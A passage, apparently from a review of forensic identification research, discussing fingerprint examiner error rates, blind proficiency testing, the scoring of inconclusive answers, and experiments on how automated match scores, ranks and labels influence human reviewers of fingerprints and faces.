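| Chinese agencies in Koehler and Liu's test | 17 of 107 | 15.9% |

The same pair posed a risk of error for all three groups. The Chinese agencies did worst, but with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. It could also come from the instructions, which followed Chinese practice in discouraging inconclusive answers. An American examiner with doubts about the ninth minutia could more easily have answered "inconclusive".

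However, removing the inconclusive option does not always produce many errors. Eldridge and colleagues removed it when they tested their own close non-matches, and cropped the latent prints to hide obvious differences. Each pair went to 40 to 47 examiners, who made very few false identifications. But the examiners knew that the study was about close non-matches and were probably on their guard. The researchers also chose the pairs at random from those they considered good close non-matches, so the pairs were not necessarily the closest available.

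In an earlier test by Langenburg and colleagues, which Eldridge and colleagues also cite, 158 experts judged five close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images and had a false identification rate of 2.2%. Close non-matches evidently vary a lot in how likely they are to mislead examiners, so an examiner's error rate on them is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs.

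The difference affects how much weight an examiner's opinion should carry. In the 2025 study, examiners made identifications on 62.6% of mated pairs and 0.2% of nonmated ones, so an identification had a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 300. On pairs like Koehler and Liu's, an identification would have an LR of only about 4.6 (1 ÷ 0.217), even if examiners identified every mated pair. Koehler and Liu conclude that an identification may be worth less than people believe when the risk of a close non-match is high.

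### Tests hidden in casework

Researchers choose the pairs in a black-box study, but an examiner doing casework must depend on the search to supply the right person. The Houston Forensic Science Center tests this whole process by inserting fake cases into its ordinary work, so examiners do not know which cases are tests.

*Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 latent prints from 144 of these cases. Examiners judged 92% of the prints good enough to search. The true source was in the database for 302 of them. Examiners never associated a print with the wrong person, but for 41% of all the prints, they reported no association even though the true source was in the database.

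Nearly all of these misses were failed searches, in which the examiner never saw the true source, rather than erroneous exclusions. When the true source was in the database, it appeared among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. The published percentages imply that about 126 prints had the true source on the list, and examiners overlooked it only twice. CSAFE, the American research centre that funded the work, calls both kinds of miss false negatives in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025).

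Houston examiners recognised about 98% of the sources on the list, while participants in the 2025 study identified 62.6% of mated pairs. These rates are not directly comparable, because the Houston figure covers only prints for which the search had placed the source near the top of the list, and these are likely to be easier. An association in Houston is also a preliminary finding, not yet a full identification.

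Training examiners to compare prints better would therefore do little to recover the missing 58%. A laboratory would have to improve the encoding, search again with different minutiae, try another database or look further down the list. CSAFE puts the expected top-ten rate at 53.4%, based on the quality of the prints. That figure equals the prints' average score, out of 100, from a program that predicts search success, so the shortfall could come from the prediction as well as from the search.

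Examiners reached the correct result for 67.7% of the prints that the quality program rated "good", 54.4% of those it rated "bad" and 31.0% of those it rated "ugly".

According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions*, searches in real cases in Houston in 2018 were nearly five times as likely to lead to an association in the county's or the FBI's system as in the state's. The systems hold different people's prints and use different software, so the gap does not show that the state's software is worse. Results also differed by examiner, with one making associations in 13.3% of searches and another in 27.1%.

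When the source is missing from the list, the examiner has to reject every candidate or leave the question open. If the 0.2% rate from the 2025 study applied separately to each of ten candidates, examiners would make a false identification on about 2% of such lists. In Houston, about 220 searches did not return the true source. A 2% rate would predict about four false identifications in those searches, but the examiners made none.

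The multiplication probably overstates the risk, because candidates further down the list look less alike and because one examiner made most of the errors behind the 0.2%. The Houston result is encouraging, but zero errors in 220 lists is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4% per list, and the result comes from a single laboratory with an unusually active testing programme.

### Examiners who know they are being tested

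Participants in both FBI studies knew they were taking part in research. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, point out that this could make examiners more cautious than usual, because they want their field to look reliable, or less careful, because nobody will go to prison if they are wrong. Luby and Kadane consider the 2011 rate of about one false identification in a thousand too low to be believable for any human judgement, and compare it with error rates of 2% to 4% in diagnostic radiology.

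Some direct evidence comes from Houston's firearms section, which also receives hidden tests. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist, analysed the results with the laboratory's staff (Undark, 2026). Examiners sometimes worked out that a case was a test, and they then appeared to give more inconclusive answers and fewer identifications and exclusions, according to Naked Capitalism's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). If fingerprint examiners do the same, a black-box study will tend to undercount both false identifications and false exclusions.

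Ulery and colleagues replied in 2011 that hidden tests are hard to run across many agencies, because most work involves physical evidence and every laboratory has its own procedures. A hidden test usually covers only one laboratory, while a declared study can reach examiners from all over the country. Ordinary proficiency tests are not a good substitute, because they use high-quality prints and are not especially difficult, as Kelley, Gardner and colleagues found in *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?* (2020).

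Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-box Studies*, object that volunteers may not represent examiners in general. They found evidence that the participants in a well-known firearms study may make fewer errors than the wider group they came from. They also object to ignoring missing answers, which they found probably made the error rates in a recent latent print study too low. This would happen if examiners tended to skip the pairs they were most likely to get wrong.

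Researchers can reduce this problem through study design. *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022), which defends a similar study of handwriting, explains that participants could not choose which comparisons to complete, and that the order kept the difficulty representative even for someone who finished only half. The 2025 fingerprint study also prevented skipping, but the examiners completed only about 91% of the comparisons assigned to them. Weaker examiners can still drop out of a study that uses a fixed order to stop people from avoiding hard pairs.

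### Counting inconclusive answers

Both FBI studies counted inconclusive answers in the total but not as errors. Critics say this makes the error rates look better than they are, because an examiner can avoid an error by answering "inconclusive". Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, made this objection to the handwriting study and argued for leaving inconclusives out of the total. Hicklin and colleagues replied that they did not count inconclusives as correct either, and that they had published several rates so readers could choose.

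The next table shows how much the choice matters. The 2011 figures are Luby and Kadane's, and the 2025 figures are calculated from the outcome rates above. All exclude "no value" answers.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Nonmated, 2011 | Nonmated, 2025 | Mated, 2011 | Mated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Left out | 0.2% | 0.3% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
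| Errors | 21% | 16% | 55% | 26% |

The false identification rate changes little if inconclusive decisions are left out, but greatly if they are counted as errors. Counting them as errors treats an examiner who declines to judge a print too smudged to compare the same as one who identifies the wrong person.

Luby and Kadane look for a middle way by asking whether inconclusive answers come from the items or from the examiners. If everyone finds the same few pairs inconclusive, the pairs are probably too poor to judge. If a few examiners answer "inconclusive" to almost everything, the examiners are the cause. Luby and Kadane measure how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners and between pairs, and attribute to examiners a share equal to:

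examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + item variance)

In the fuller model, which allows for examiners having seen different pairs, examiners were responsible for 6.7% of the inconclusive decisions on mated pairs and 20% of those on nonmated pairs in the 2011 study. Adding these decisions to the errors gives "failure rates" of 10.6% for mated pairs and 4.2% for nonmated pairs. Nearly all of the 4.2% consists of cases where examiners failed to exclude someone and were responsible for that under this method, so it is not the rate at which they implicated the wrong person.

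In *‘Inconclusives’: Divide and Conquer?*, Biedermann welcomes the attention to individual examiners but doubts that the rate is meaningful. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made no claim about the source that could be compared with the truth. Biedermann asks how a fixed share of inconclusive answers can count as potential errors if no single one can be an error.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, recommend against reducing performance to two error rates. They give the example of a method that returns "inconclusive" for every pair, which never makes an error but is useless. They recommend publishing the rate of every answer for mated and nonmated pairs, as in the first table above. They also discuss a proposal by Guyll and colleagues to calculate an LR for each answer, which avoids labeling any answer right or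 wrong.

In the 2025 study, inconclusive answers were about 1.4 times as common on mated pairs as on nonmated ones, so an inconclusive answer is very weak evidence for a common source. Exclusions were about 17 times as common on nonmated pairs as on mated ones. These ratios do not apply to other fields. In a bullet test that Luby and Kadane analysed, examiners failed to reach a conclusion about three times as often on different-source items as on same-source ones, so the lack of a conclusion in that test was evidence against a common source.

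This approach seems the most useful for a court, but Biedermann points out that the ratio measures the average strength of an examiner's statement as evidence and does not account for the quality of the print in the case. An identification from a clear latent print with 20 minutiae and one from a smear with nine would both get an LR of about 300, although the clear print is much stronger evidence.

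### Accuracy without the score

In the FBI studies, examiners compared one latent print with one exemplar at a time. In casework, they may see a ranked list with a score beside each name, and experiments have shown that rank and score can affect their decisions. A low error rate on single pairs therefore does not prove that examiners do equally well when they can see the scores.

A defender of these studies could say that they are meant to measure how well examiners read ridges, and that showing a score would mix the program's skill with theirs. The Houston tests cover normal working conditions, including the candidate list. But they do not compare examiners with and without certain information, so the results do not show whether the list helped or harmed.

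Combining the examiner's opinion with the score also requires error rates for pairs with similar scores, rather than just an average error rate. As an invented example, the average of 0.2% could come from error rates of 0.1% on the lowest-scoring nine-tenths of nonmated pairs and 1.1% on the highest-scoring tenth. If examiners identified 80% of mated pairs with equally high scores, an identification of such a pair would have an LR of about 73 instead of 300.

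## Experiments that alter the score or rank a reviewer sees

Researchers can test whether an automated score or rank sways reviewers by showing different people the same two images and changing only the score or rank attributed to the machine. Because the images are the same, they cannot explain differences in the reviewers' answers beyond those expected by chance.

A candidate list can influence a reviewer through rank or score. Rank has an effect if the reviewer's answer changes when the same record moves to another place in the list, and score has an effect if the answer changes when the number beside the record changes. In an ordinary list, the record at rank 1 also has the highest score, so an experimenter has to vary them separately to measure each effect. Some systems also give an outright answer, such as "match", which may have its own effect.

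### Moving the true match up and down the list

The main evidence on working fingerprint examiners comes from Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. They sent altered candidate lists to 23 qualified examiners, 11 of them certified by the International Association for Identification. The examiners received the lists through remote-comparison software as part of their normal work and did not know they were in a study.

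For the first experiment, the researchers chose 160 latent prints of medium or low quality and searched them against a NIST collection of just over 3,000 people's fingerprints. Half of the searches produced lists of 10 candidates and half produced lists of 20. The researchers made five versions of each list. One had no true match, and in the other four they placed the true match at rank 1, near the top, near the bottom or in last place. Each examiner received one version for each latent print and had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200, of which 1,832 were with the true match.

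Examiners missed the true match in 502 of those 1,832 comparisons (27.4%) by calling it an exclusion or inconclusive. The counts in the table follow from the percentages Dror and Wertheim published.

| Place of the true match | Comparisons | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 920 | 241 | 26.2% |
| Rank 2 (of 10) or 3 (of 20) | 304 | 86 | 28.3% |
| Rank 8 (of 10) or 15 (of 20) | 304 | 95 | 31.3% |
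| Last | 304 | 80 | 26.3% |

Examiners missed the true match about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last. If rank had no effect, differences this large would turn up about a third of the time (p = 0.34), so the experiment found no main effect of rank on misses, though it could have failed to detect a modest one. Examiners missed 28.6% of true matches listed below rank 1, 2.4 percentage points more than at rank 1. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 points fewer misses to 6 or 7 points more.

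Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was at rank 1 than when it was lower down, and shorter comparisons led to more misses. Rank and comparison time interacted in a model that included both (p = 0.007). In quick comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a match below rank 1 than one at rank 1, but this gap shrank in long comparisons.

Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners miss matches because they hurry over low-ranked candidates. The data fit this account but do not establish it, because the researchers randomized the ranks but not the comparison times. An examiner may finish quickly because a smudged print has little detail to compare, and a match to such a print is easy to miss at any rank. Dror and Wertheim describe the link between time and errors as a correlation. If low ranks had caused many extra misses, the overall miss rates should have differed more than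 they did.

### False identifications near the top

The examiners also made 49 false identifications. On some lists, an examiner identified two or more candidates, although at most one could be right. Examiners told the researchers the likely cause was clicking a button several times or clicking the wrong one. Dror and Wertheim classed every false identification on such a list as a possible "clerical" error, which removed 37 of the 49 and left 12.

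This rule is debatable because a second identification on a list shows an error, but the cause may have been poor judgement or inattention rather than a clerical slip. Dror and Wertheim point out that bias could itself reduce attention, so they analysed the errors both ways.

| | All false identifications | Without "clerical" errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 49 | 12 |
| Share of all comparisons | 0.09% | 0.02% |
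| More common near the top of 10-candidate lists? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| More common near the top of 20-candidate lists? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Unclear (p = 0.09) |
| The same, only 10-candidate lists with the true match | Unclear (p = 0.09) | Unclear (p = 0.10) |
| The same, only 20-candidate lists with the true match | Yes (p < 0.001), from four errors | No errors to analyse |

False identifications clearly clustered near the top of the list. Examiners may have made these errors because of the candidates' rank, their resemblance to the latent print, or both. In this experiment, the researchers moved only the true match and left the other candidates in the order the search had given them, so the wrong candidate nearest the top was usually also the one most like the latent print.

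Dror and Wertheim reject resemblance as the explanation. They argue that it would cause false identifications only on lists without the true match, because on other lists the true match would be the most similar print. But the examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches, and they judged every candidate separately. An examiner who fails to see the agreement in the true match can still be misled by another person's print, and the most misleading of these prints is likely to be near the top of the list. The argument also depends on very few errors, including the four on 20-candidate lists, all of which disappear under the clerical rule.

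Research on faces shows that close resemblance can mislead reviewers even when they see no score. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained people to judge face pairs without seeing any program's output. Most were nonmated pairs to which commercial programs had given high scores. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the nonmated pairs with scores that one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 such pairs reach, and 21% of those with scores that only one in 100,000 to one in a million reach. If fingerprint examiners respond to resemblance in the same way, their errors would cluster at the top of a ranked list even if they never looked at the ranks.

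People may also favour the first item they see, regardless of the score a machine gives it. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers who picked out images similar to a reference image tended to choose those displayed closest to it, even though the order was random. The bias was statistically significant but had little effect on the project's results. Part of any rank effect could therefore come from the screen layout rather than from trust in the program.

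### Altering the scores

Dror and Wertheim ran two more experiments with new sets of prints. In both, they spread the scores on some lists further apart, which gave some candidates artificially high scores. In both, they also reordered some lists by pairing images with scores at random, so that neither rank nor score reflected resemblance. The third experiment also varied the true match's position on the list.

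| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 55,200 | 55,200 | 55,220 |
| True matches compared | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| True matches missed | 502 (27.4%) | 304 (24.8%) | 285 (15.6%) |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |
| Did spreading the scores change misses? | Not tested | No clear effect (p = 0.19) | No clear effect (p = 0.47) |
| Did reordering change misses? | Not tested | More misses (p = 0.004) | No clear effect (p = 0.57) |

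Spreading the scores had no main effect on misses in either experiment. In the second experiment, it also had no clear effect on false identifications, although there was weak evidence of an increase on 20-candidate lists (p = 0.07). Dror and Wertheim state in their abstract that examiners were "unaffected by the scores of the matching prints".

That is too strong, because other results in the same report suggest that scores had some influence. In the second experiment, reordering roughly halved the average score beside the true match, from 2,936 to 1,539, so score could explain the extra misses on reordered lists as easily as rank could. Examiners also missed fewer true matches with high scores, and comparison time mattered less for those matches. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners were deferring to the score, but on the lists left in their original order, the high-scoring matches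 may have been clearer.

In the third experiment, examiners spent longer on true matches with higher scores, but the place of the true match made no clear difference to the time they spent (p = 0.30). The main effect of rank from the first experiment therefore did not recur. The researchers also built a more complex model of the misses by discarding factors that did not improve it. This model contained several interactions involving scores, and its main effects of comparison time and place were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Searching for the best-fitting model can make chance patterns look significant, so these results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

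The second experiment does not settle why false identifications cluster at the top of the list. If examiners still made most of these errors there when the order was random, resemblance could not be the cause, but the researchers did not report the clustering separately for reordered lists. The experiment produced only 31 false identifications, too few for them to analyse combinations of factors.

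Later summaries have made the findings sound firmer. The abstract of the journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), reports that the position of the true match affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, but doesn't mention that this depended on comparison time. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) goes further, reporting that the researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top, whether or not it was a match. The 2012 article describes the first experiment, which comprised 55,200 comparisons and in which the researchers moved only the true match. Examiners identified it 73.8% of the time at rank 1 and 71.4% of the time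 lower down, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Random scores beside innocent faces

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment tested scores more directly, though on members of the public. They recruited American adults online and analysed answers from 149, after excluding seven who had guessed the study's purpose. Participants saw a surveillance image of a real robbery suspect, a white man, and three photographs that a face recognition program had supposedly returned. The researchers had found the three men through an image search and presumed them innocent. Each photograph came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. The computer paired the faces with the scores at random, so each man had the top score for some participants and the bottom score for others.

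Participants rated how similar each man looked to the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then chose one of the three men or "none of them".

| Score shown | Mean similarity rating | Share of the 110 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated the same face about one point more similar when it had a score of 98 than when it had a score of 84. But the 110 people who picked someone divided almost equally among the three. Stewart and Kukucka had predicted that the score would affect both the ratings and the choices, but only the prediction about ratings held.

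The experiment did not separate the effect of score on the ratings from the effect of order. The man with the score of 98 always came first, the man with 90 second and the man with 84 third. A preference for the first face, or a habit of becoming stricter with each one, would produce the same pattern as the scores.

The result for choices does not rule out a moderate effect, because the 95% confidence interval for the top-scoring man's share of the 110 choices runs from about 26% to 43%. The experiment also had no group that saw these faces without scores, so it could not show whether the scores, which all sound high, encouraged people to pick someone at all. In a second task without scores, 57% of participants picked someone, compared with 74% here, but that task used different faces, which people in a pilot study had found less similar to the suspect.

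In that second task, the same participants compared another robbery suspect with three more men, this time with biographical details instead of scores. Each man was randomly assigned a different history, either convictions for similar crimes, imprisonment at the time of the crime or service in the Coast Guard. The details had only a weak effect on the ratings. The man with the convictions averaged 3.53, compared with 3.22 for the prisoner and 3.14 for the veteran, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance. But of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the prisoner and 23% the veteran.

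The scores changed ratings but not choices, while the criminal record changed choices and had little effect on ratings. A story about a man's past may persuade people more than a number when they are deciding who committed a crime. However, all the men in the biographical task were Black and most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and hard comparisons leave more room for bias. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

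Participants also did badly on an attention check that asked which of six statements about the candidates were true. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one error, which would have left only 21 of the 149. They kept everyone rather than change the rule after seeing the results, and they argue that inattentive participants weaken the measured effects. This is plausible, and it makes the lack of an effect on choices harder to interpret, since some people may have forgotten the scores by the time they chose. Inattention may also explain why so many picked a man who had been in prison at the time of the robbery.

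### When the machine gives an answer

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of showing people a same-or-different label instead of a score. They gave volunteers paper booklets with 12 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person, and analysed 343 responses. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from either a computer or another person. There were two versions of the labelled booklet, so each pair had the "same" label for half of the labelled group and the "different" label for the rest.

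| Label shown | Nonmated pairs called "same" | Mated pairs called "same" | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |

A "same" label made people more likely to answer "same", whether or not the label was correct. Howard and colleagues found that the labels had no clear effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell mated pairs from nonmated ones. The labels did shift the criterion, which is how alike two faces must look before someone calls them the same. This counts against Fysh and Bindemann's earlier suggestion that labels distract people from the faces.

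Average accuracy barely changed because each label was wrong as often as it was right, but the value of an individual answer did change. Without a label, an answer of "same" had a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 3.7 (70% ÷ 19%). After a "same" label, the LR was about 2.9, so a "same" answer that agreed with the machine was slightly weaker evidence than one given without a label.

The shift was modest. On the seven-point certainty scale, the average rating for a pair was 0.39 points higher with a "same" label than with a "different" one. Labels had nearly the same effect whether they came from a person or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted computers. A second fingerprint examiner who knows the first one's conclusion may therefore face much the same pressure as one who sees the software's conclusion.

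*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared two forms of output from a real program. Londoners judged 160 face pairs, first alone and then with the program's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The program was right about every pair, and both groups improved by about the same amount. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", which is dangerous when, as here, only a tenth of the pairs show different people and the task is to catch them.

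The scores helped people judge how far to trust the program. Participants who saw them gained more confidence in a mated pair the further its score was above the threshold (a correlation of 0.68). Those who saw only the verdict gained about as much confidence in borderline pairs as in clear ones. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing the score. However, the two groups took part in consecutive experiments, so people were not randomly assigned to a format. The program was also always right, so the experiments did not test the effect of a misleading score.

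These results suggest why Howard and colleagues found an effect on answers when Stewart and Kukucka did not. Reviewers can use a label directly as their answer, but they have to decide what a score of 98 means for theirs. The tasks also differed, as Howard and colleagues asked about each pair separately, while Stewart and Kukucka asked people to choose among three men, all with high scores. Nobody has yet randomly assigned trained examiners to see a score, a label or neither.

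### Expertise and time

The fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study were professionals doing what they believed was real work, whereas the face studies used members of the public with nothing at stake. Research in other fields gives some support for treating these groups differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that all four studies that reported no automation bias had used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the studies that did report it had used online workers with no stake in the task.

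Experience does not reliably protect reviewers, though. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Like Howard's volunteers, the radiologists saw a proposed answer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, know from daily work that the top candidate is often the wrong person.

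Expertise could also make people too dismissive of a program. Kokje (2026) cites research in which people who considered themselves experts resisted advice from AI because they were overconfident in their own ability. Natural talent seems to be separate from both training and confidence. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short security-camera-style videos, sometimes with a statement that the face they were about to see did or did not match. The statements influenced their answers, and people with better face recognition ability were no less susceptible. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a "super-recogniser", so the study provides little evidence about the super-recognisers whom some police forces recruit.

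No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown altered scores to trained forensic examiners. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) recruited 129 participants from the general public, but they call for tests on people with face-matching expertise or experience of automated systems. The participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, answered, saw a simulated program's verdict and answered again.

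This design controls viewing time, which Dror and Wertheim only observed. Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a 2-second look and on 14.8% after a 10-second look. The difference is consistent with people relying more on a machine when they have had less time to look. It also has a simpler cause, since hurried first answers were more often wrong and so disagreed more often with the program, which was right 92.3% of the time. Participants did not adopt significantly more of the program's errors when hurried, but the program made only two errors at each time limit, too few for a sensitive test.

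Confidence made a clearer difference. When the program was wrong, people switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had first been guessing, but in only 6.7% where they had felt certain. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, similarly found that an algorithm's decision had more influence when masks hid part of the face. The risk with latent prints is therefore likely to be greatest for smudged or partial marks, which give the examiner the least information. Dror and Wertheim used medium- and low-quality prints for this reason and still found no main effect of altered scores on misses.

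### Hiding scores, ranks and labels

Dror and Wertheim thought it premature to recommend shuffling candidate lists on the basis of one study, and they pointed out that ranks might help examiners more than they bias them. The later face studies strengthen the case for hiding the output until the examiner has reached an opinion, but mainly for labels and for people without forensic training.

A laboratory that wants to hide this information from examiners has to hide all of it. If it only deletes the scores from a ranked list, examiners can still see the ranks, and if it only shuffles the list, they can use the scores to restore the order. Removing the scores but keeping the software's verdict may be the worst compromise. The Case AFIS software used in Maine shows a green tick and the word "IDENT", which is the kind of verdict that swayed people in the face experiments.

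Shuffling might also make examiners miss more true matches, as they did on reordered lists in the second fingerprint experiment. But that experiment tested misleading ranks and scores, not openly shuffled lists. Its lists still showed scores that examiners had no reason to doubt, so a true match at the bottom looked like a poor candidate. An examiner who sees no scores and knows the order is random would have no reason to neglect the bottom of the list.

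Revealing the output after the first opinion does not prevent bias either. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study gave their own answer first, but in 138 of the 774 cases where the program was wrong (18%), they switched from a correct answer to the program's incorrect one. This order does put both answers on record, so a laboratory can see how often its examiners change their minds after seeing a score.

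Some false identifications would remain even if scores were hidden, because a close non-match would still look similar. Measuring how many hiding them would prevent requires a large experiment. In the 2025 FBI study, examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of nonmated candidates. If hiding the scores and ranks halved that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 nonmated comparisons with the information visible and another 23,500 with it hidden to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every comparison were independent. Dror and Wertheim's first experiment had more than 53,000 nonmated comparisons in total, but its candidates came from a collection of only about 3,000 people, which was unlikely to contain many convincing look-alikes.

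## Experiments comparing experts, algorithms and the two combined

A laboratory that hides the match score until the examiner has reached an opinion ends up with two judgements of the same pair and needs a way to combine them. If the program is much more accurate than the examiner, the laboratory might do better using the score alone. Researchers have studied this question mostly with faces, and less often with voices and cartridge cases.

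### Two ways to join a person and a program

In one design, the person and the program judge each pair independently, and a formula merges their answers, usually by averaging them. Researchers call this fusion. In another design, the person sees the program's answer before making the final decision. Border officers who supervise automatic passport gates and police operators who review candidate lists work this way.

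Either design is worth using only if it performs better than both the expert alone and the algorithm alone, because an algorithm can make an expert much more accurate and still perform better by itself than the two do together.

In an invented example, a program, an examiner and a weak reviewer each rate four pairs from −3 (certainly different sources) to +3 (certainly the same source). Any rating above zero counts as "same". The weak reviewer thinks the two items in every pair look different.

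| Pair | Program | Examiner | Average of program and examiner | Weak reviewer | Average of program and weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mated | −1 | +2 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| B, mated | +2 | +3 | +2.5 | −3 | −0.5 |
| C, nonmated | −3 | −2 | −2.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| D, nonmated | −3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct answers | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The program is wrong about A and the examiner is wrong about D. In both cases the correct rating is also the more certain one, so the average is right about all four pairs. If the examiner had also rated A at −1, averaging would not have corrected the program's error.

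The weak reviewer's −3 brings the average for B below zero, so the combination does worse than the program alone. Giving the program's rating three times the weight raises B to +0.75. The combination then gets three pairs right, the same number as the program alone. To choose the weights, a laboratory needs to measure how accurate the program and the reviewer each are on items of known source.

In a plain average, someone who always answers +3 or −3 has more influence on the result than a more cautious colleague, whether or not they are more accurate. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale like this one, while super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural talent for faces, mostly gave ratings near the ends.

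A laboratory can calibrate the average rating to get a single likelihood ratio (LR), which avoids the double counting that comes from multiplying two.

### Averaging the judgements of examiners and programs

The best-known evidence for fusion comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), by Phillips, Yates and colleagues. They tested professional facial examiners, who worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools, along with super-recognisers and facial reviewers with forensic training. Fingerprint examiners and students took the same test for comparison. Four neural networks developed between 2015 and 2017 also took it.

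O'Toole (2020) summarises the results in *Design and Implementation of Forensic Facial Identification Experts Test*, a report on the project for the US Justice Department. The three groups of face specialists did better than the fingerprint examiners and the students, although individuals varied widely. The networks all scored within the human range, and the newest scored above the median facial examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings gave substantially better results than individual ratings, and it helped the weaker examiners most. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best network was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings.

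This resembles the first half of the invented example, in which two partners of similar ability make partly different errors. The result does not show that adding an examiner's judgment would improve on the accuracy of a program that is far more accurate than the examiner.

Averaging people's separate judgments may also work as well as discussion. In another experiment that O'Toole describes, Jeckeln and colleagues compared people who judged faces alone, pairs who discussed each decision, and pairs whose separate ratings were averaged. Both kinds of pair were more accurate than individuals, and discussion had no advantage over averaging. Pairs who talked were about as accurate as their better member. Averaging eight people's separate ratings gave almost perfect accuracy.

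Face recognition programs have improved greatly since 2017. One research network correctly classified all 168 pairs in the Expertise in Facial Comparison Test, a set of difficult face pairs on which members of the public average about 76%. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that forensic examiners averaged 90% on another difficult test, seven super-recognisers 97% and students 82%. With candidate lists, examiners averaged 69%, super-recognisers 76% and students 46%. The differences between examiners and super-recognisers could be due to chance.

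The best programs now outperform nearly everyone on clear photographs. When a program makes no errors on a test, a human has nothing to correct, so fusion can help only on harder material. Programs still perform poorly on some of that material, such as the simulated video in Geradts's test. But no examiner judged those videos, so the result does not show whether people would have done better or made different errors.

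*A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (2025) found that forensic facial examiners and professional teams had an advantage when masks covered part of the face.

### When people see the system's answer first

In fusion, the person and the machine judge separately, but an officer at a passport gate usually knows what the machine decided. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this by labelling face pairs on screen as "same" or "different". Most labels were right, and people were less accurate on the pairs with wrong labels. The experiment did not test the same people without labels, so it could not show whether the person and the machine were better together.

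Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with members of the UK public, recruited online, with 38 to 53 people in each group. Each person judged 84 face pairs alone, then another 84 with a system's answer on screen. They knew that the system made mistakes and that they should correct them. Control groups, who received no help, did not improve in the second half.

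The researchers based the simulated system on the research network that had classified every pair correctly and added errors, usually on the pairs closest to the network's threshold.

| What the system was like | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate; gave only an answer | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accurate; gave an answer and a similarity value | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
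| Accurate; people knew how accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accurate; people knew only that it was right on "most" pairs | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
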